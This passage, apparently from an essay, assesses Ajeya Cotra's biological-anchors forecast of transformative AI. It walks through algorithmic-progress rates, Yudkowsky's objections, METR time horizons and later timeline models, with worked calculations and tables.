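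Her reasoning was sensible, but the study measured the wrong thing. It measured how little compute new methods needed to match the performance of 2012, while AI companies were using new methods to surpass all earlier performance. Alexander notes that later research found rates of progress differing by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Gundlach and colleagues' work on language models suggests why. They found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so an experiment at AlexNet's scale would miss most of it.

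Cotra's caps on progress added to the problem. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed better methods could cut the compute requirement at most 1,000-fold by the end of the century. If methods cut it threefold a year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years, by the end of 2026.

Some critics noticed the weakness early. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that the report depended on Moore's law continuing, but also pointed out that it took its rate of algorithmic progress from a single paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with two more years of data, guessed that the true rate was higher. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for important inputs.

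### Twenty-two years or twelve

A simplified calculation shows how much the rates matter. Suppose transformative AI requires 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training run of 2020, and effective compute grows at a constant annual rate. The wait in years is then 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor.

| Assumption | Annual growth in effective compute | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
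|---|---|---|
| The forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| With the image-classifier rate as measured | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| With Epoch AI's rate for methods | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| With Epoch AI's rate for compute as well | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the forecast gives 2042 and Epoch AI's rates give 2032. Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for nearly four years of that ten-year difference, and the choice of study accounts for about five more. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model and got an estimate of 2030 for AGI.

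The example assumes constant growth, which won't last because budgets and the length of training runs have limits, while AI that does research could speed up the search for better methods. The twelve orders of magnitude are also a guess. The calculation multiplies compute by algorithmic progress as if they were independent, but if new methods help mainly at large scale, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Finally, Cotra's model estimates when someone can afford to train the system. Building it could take longer, and so could the effect on economic growth that defines transformative AI.

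### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how the computing power needed falls as that knowledge grows. Forecasters could extrapolate the available computing power, but he thought they knew almost nothing about how the amount needed would fall. He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, and nobody would have predicted AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect the brain's operations per second, or the total number of operations in evolution, to match what engineers would need.

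Cotra had only a thin reason for using the brain as an anchor. Paul Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. If engineers usually trail evolution by a similar margin, the brain is a useful guide to what an artificial mind would require. A former Open Philanthropy grantee who still defends the approach concedes that the comparison takes up only eight pages and covers too few inventions. He also asks why it should apply to the size of a network instead of, say, the computation a brain does during childhood. That choice matters a great deal, since the two medians differ by three to ten orders of magnitude.

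Yudkowsky also thought that if deep learning needed until the 2050s, researchers would find something better in the meantime. Some arithmetic shows the force of this. Suppose Cotra's curve was right about deep learning, but each year also brought a 2% chance of an unforeseen method that needed far less compute. Her curve leaves about a 73% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by 2040. The combined chance is

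0.73 × 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.49

so the median moves twelve years earlier, to about 2040. Alexander accepts this as a sound reason to have expected AGI before 2050, although the new method has not appeared and deep learning has simply improved faster than Cotra forecast.

Yudkowsky is harder to grade because he published no distribution of his own. His best-known number, even odds on 2030, comes from a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan and was not entirely serious.

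### Did the anchors carry any information?

Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors cancel each other out, so dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days hardly changes the forecast. He couldn't decide whether this meant the method was working as intended or was just lucky.

A critic on LessWrong that month took it as evidence against the report, arguing that averaging several estimates helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not if the process that produced them is disconnected from reality. If an economist's forecast for next year's growth included a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance that aliens arrive with new technology, the two extremes might leave a sensible average, but you would still stop trusting the economist. The critic saw an anchor based on the nervous systems of worms as a similar reason to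 distrust the report.

Others made related complaints. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a review written in April 2020, chiefly criticized the report's "ecumenical" approach, which gives some probability to each of several theories that contradict one another. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Jacob Cannell wrote that most of the anchors had little basis in engineering, and that most readers would take the default median instead of entering their own assumptions.

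The anchors' effect on the date depends on how fast effective compute grows. Starting from GPT-3, and again assuming constant growth, training runs would reach the medians in roughly these years:

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
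| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, anchors that differ by thirteen orders of magnitude give AGI dates only about twelve years apart. Someone who knew the true growth rates in 2020 could have chosen almost any anchor and still predicted AGI before 2040. The anchors therefore gave some information, mainly about how late AGI was likely to be if growth continued. Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, recommended them for roughly that purpose in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. They were far too imprecise to support a median such as 2052.

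The "FLOP required with 2020 methods" may also not exist. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that if the methods of 2020 stop improving beyond some scale, no amount of compute would turn them into AGI. Mark Xu answered that each new method takes over where the last one stalls, so a forecaster can still convert later compute into 2020 equivalents at a fairly predictable rate. Daniel Kokotajlo thought 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough even with the methods of 2020. Progress since then has been steady enough to make the conversion useful, but nobody can test the original number, because no one will train an old method with 10³⁵ FLOP.

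### Were reasoning models the new paradigm?

Alexander calls the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 one of only two kinks in AI's growth, but he does not think it was the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Yudkowsky compared that change to aviation, where nobody could have built an airplane in 1900 at any price and many people could by 1920. Reasoning models are still language models, and their abilities still grow with compute.

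The LessWrong reply disagreed. Each previous numbered GPT model had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4 and was still a large improvement. Developers had found a second way to turn compute into ability, by letting the model produce more text for each answer. The reply argued that this was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about, since Cotra's forecast depended on how ability grows with training compute.

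A commenter defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. The commenter also argued that reinforcement learning yields far less per unit of compute than pre-training, that it had improved rapidly partly because developers started from almost nothing, and that its benefits had been less general than people expected.

If, as Epoch AI estimates, reasoning models matched earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training, the new method was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training, or about one year of progress at the recent rate. Cotra's model can account for that as a burst of algorithmic progress. But that figure is an average, and the gain varied widely between tasks. Ten times more pre-training would not have taken GPT-4o to the research-level mathematics of 2026, so Yudkowsky's description fits better in that field. Even there, the new method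 built on the old one, so a forecaster who expected something to replace deep learning would have been wrong.

### Testing the horizons

METR's time horizons seem to directly test Cotra's short, medium and long anchors. The November 2026 figure, about a working week, is well inside her medium range. Alexander used the figures available in February, when the horizon was approaching one day, to rule out the short-horizon anchor. He reasoned that AI could already do most tasks that take seconds but was not yet transformative.

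This conclusion is premature because the two horizons measure different things. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Cotra's effective horizon describes how much experience the model needs, during training, before it gets useful feedback. Her short-horizon anchor predicts that a brain-sized model could become transformative after 10³¹ FLOP of training with quick feedback, and nobody has trained on that scale. The largest runs of 2026 used a little over 10²⁷ FLOP. With six years of threefold gains in efficiency, that is equivalent to about

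10²⁷ × 3⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP

with 2020 methods, still about a factor of ten short.

The time horizons do support one of Cotra's reasons for thinking that long feedback might be unnecessary. Language models train mostly on tasks with quick feedback, yet they now complete week-long projects, so skills learned over short horizons evidently carry over to longer ones, at least in software. Her assumption about model size also looks too high for this kind of work. Kimi K2, a strong Chinese model released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly a three-hundredth of the 3 × 10¹⁴ she assumed.

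The lifetime anchor has fared worst. Effective compute passed its median of 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2025 without producing transformative AI, though the anchor's wide distribution also allowed for much larger requirements. The medium- and long-horizon anchors remain untested. If AI needs months of feedback to learn a new job, as people do, their estimates of how much more compute is needed could still prove right.

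### Did Open Philanthropy want a later date?

Yudkowsky has suggested that the institution behind the report partly shaped its conclusion. He wrote that a bureaucracy can always find a sincere person to produce 169 pages of equations and graphs whose conclusion will not shock anyone. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), he argued that a median of thirty years had controlled which projects Open Philanthropy funded and which ideas it promoted. He asked insiders for evidence that people with shorter timelines had real power over funding before ChatGPT.

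The replies were mixed. The former grantee agreed that a thirty-year median was a fair summary of the organization's view in 2020, but he recalled a staff member refusing to tell grantees what Open Philanthropy believed, to keep them from adjusting their views to match. He also doubted that these beliefs much affected grants for technical research, because people almost always prefer to plan for shorter timelines and higher risks, where they have more influence over what happens. Another reader remembered a private event in 2018 at which two people close to the organization took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, for fear of drawing others into the race to build AI. An engineer who worked on Davidson's model said that its basic argument had existed since December 2021, so Open Philanthropy had not waited for ChatGPT to consider earlier dates.

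Some of Cotra's choices fit Yudkowsky's theory. She slowed the measured rate of algorithmic progress, capped its total and discounted the cheapest training runs, all of which made the date later. She also described her long-horizon anchor as a default that "errs conservative". But a forecaster trying not to shock anyone would probably not have predicted a billion-dollar training run by 2025, almost thirty times the superforecasters' later figure for 2024. Her median was also nine years earlier than the median of machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016. Ordinary caution explains her choices at least as well as pressure does, and none of the replies describes anyone asking her for a later date.

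### What later models kept

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. By then she thought that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the wider transformation, and that quick feedback might be enough to train one. Her short-term forecasts have been very good since. According to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, she came third among more than 400 people in a survey of AI forecasts for 2025, and she now works on risk assessment at METR.

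Davidson kept the anchors as one input but let AI's contribution to research raise the growth rate. Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, dropped them. He recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, replacing each value with one he found more plausible, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked what the method was worth if it could support 2030 as easily as 2050, and suspected that people chose the inputs to match their intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. Some colleagues still dispute that his recent forecasts derive from Cotra's work, but both extrapolate a measured quantity to an estimated threshold.

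In the newer models the measured quantity is often METR's time horizon. In a 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo estimated that it was doubling every four months and his colleague Eli Lifland every four and a half, where both had previously said five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold for an AI that can take over a company's programming. He had thought it would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, and after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he reduced this to one year. If h is the current horizon, H the threshold and d the doubling time, then

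time remaining = d × log₂(H / h)

With a doubling time of four months, cutting the threshold from three years to one makes the forecast date only about six months earlier. Even if the extrapolated horizons are 33 to 41 times too long, as Naam found, correcting them delays the date by less than two years. As in Cotra's model, a large error in the threshold has a limited effect on the date while growth is fast. If the doubling time rose to a year, the same correction would delay the date by more than five years.
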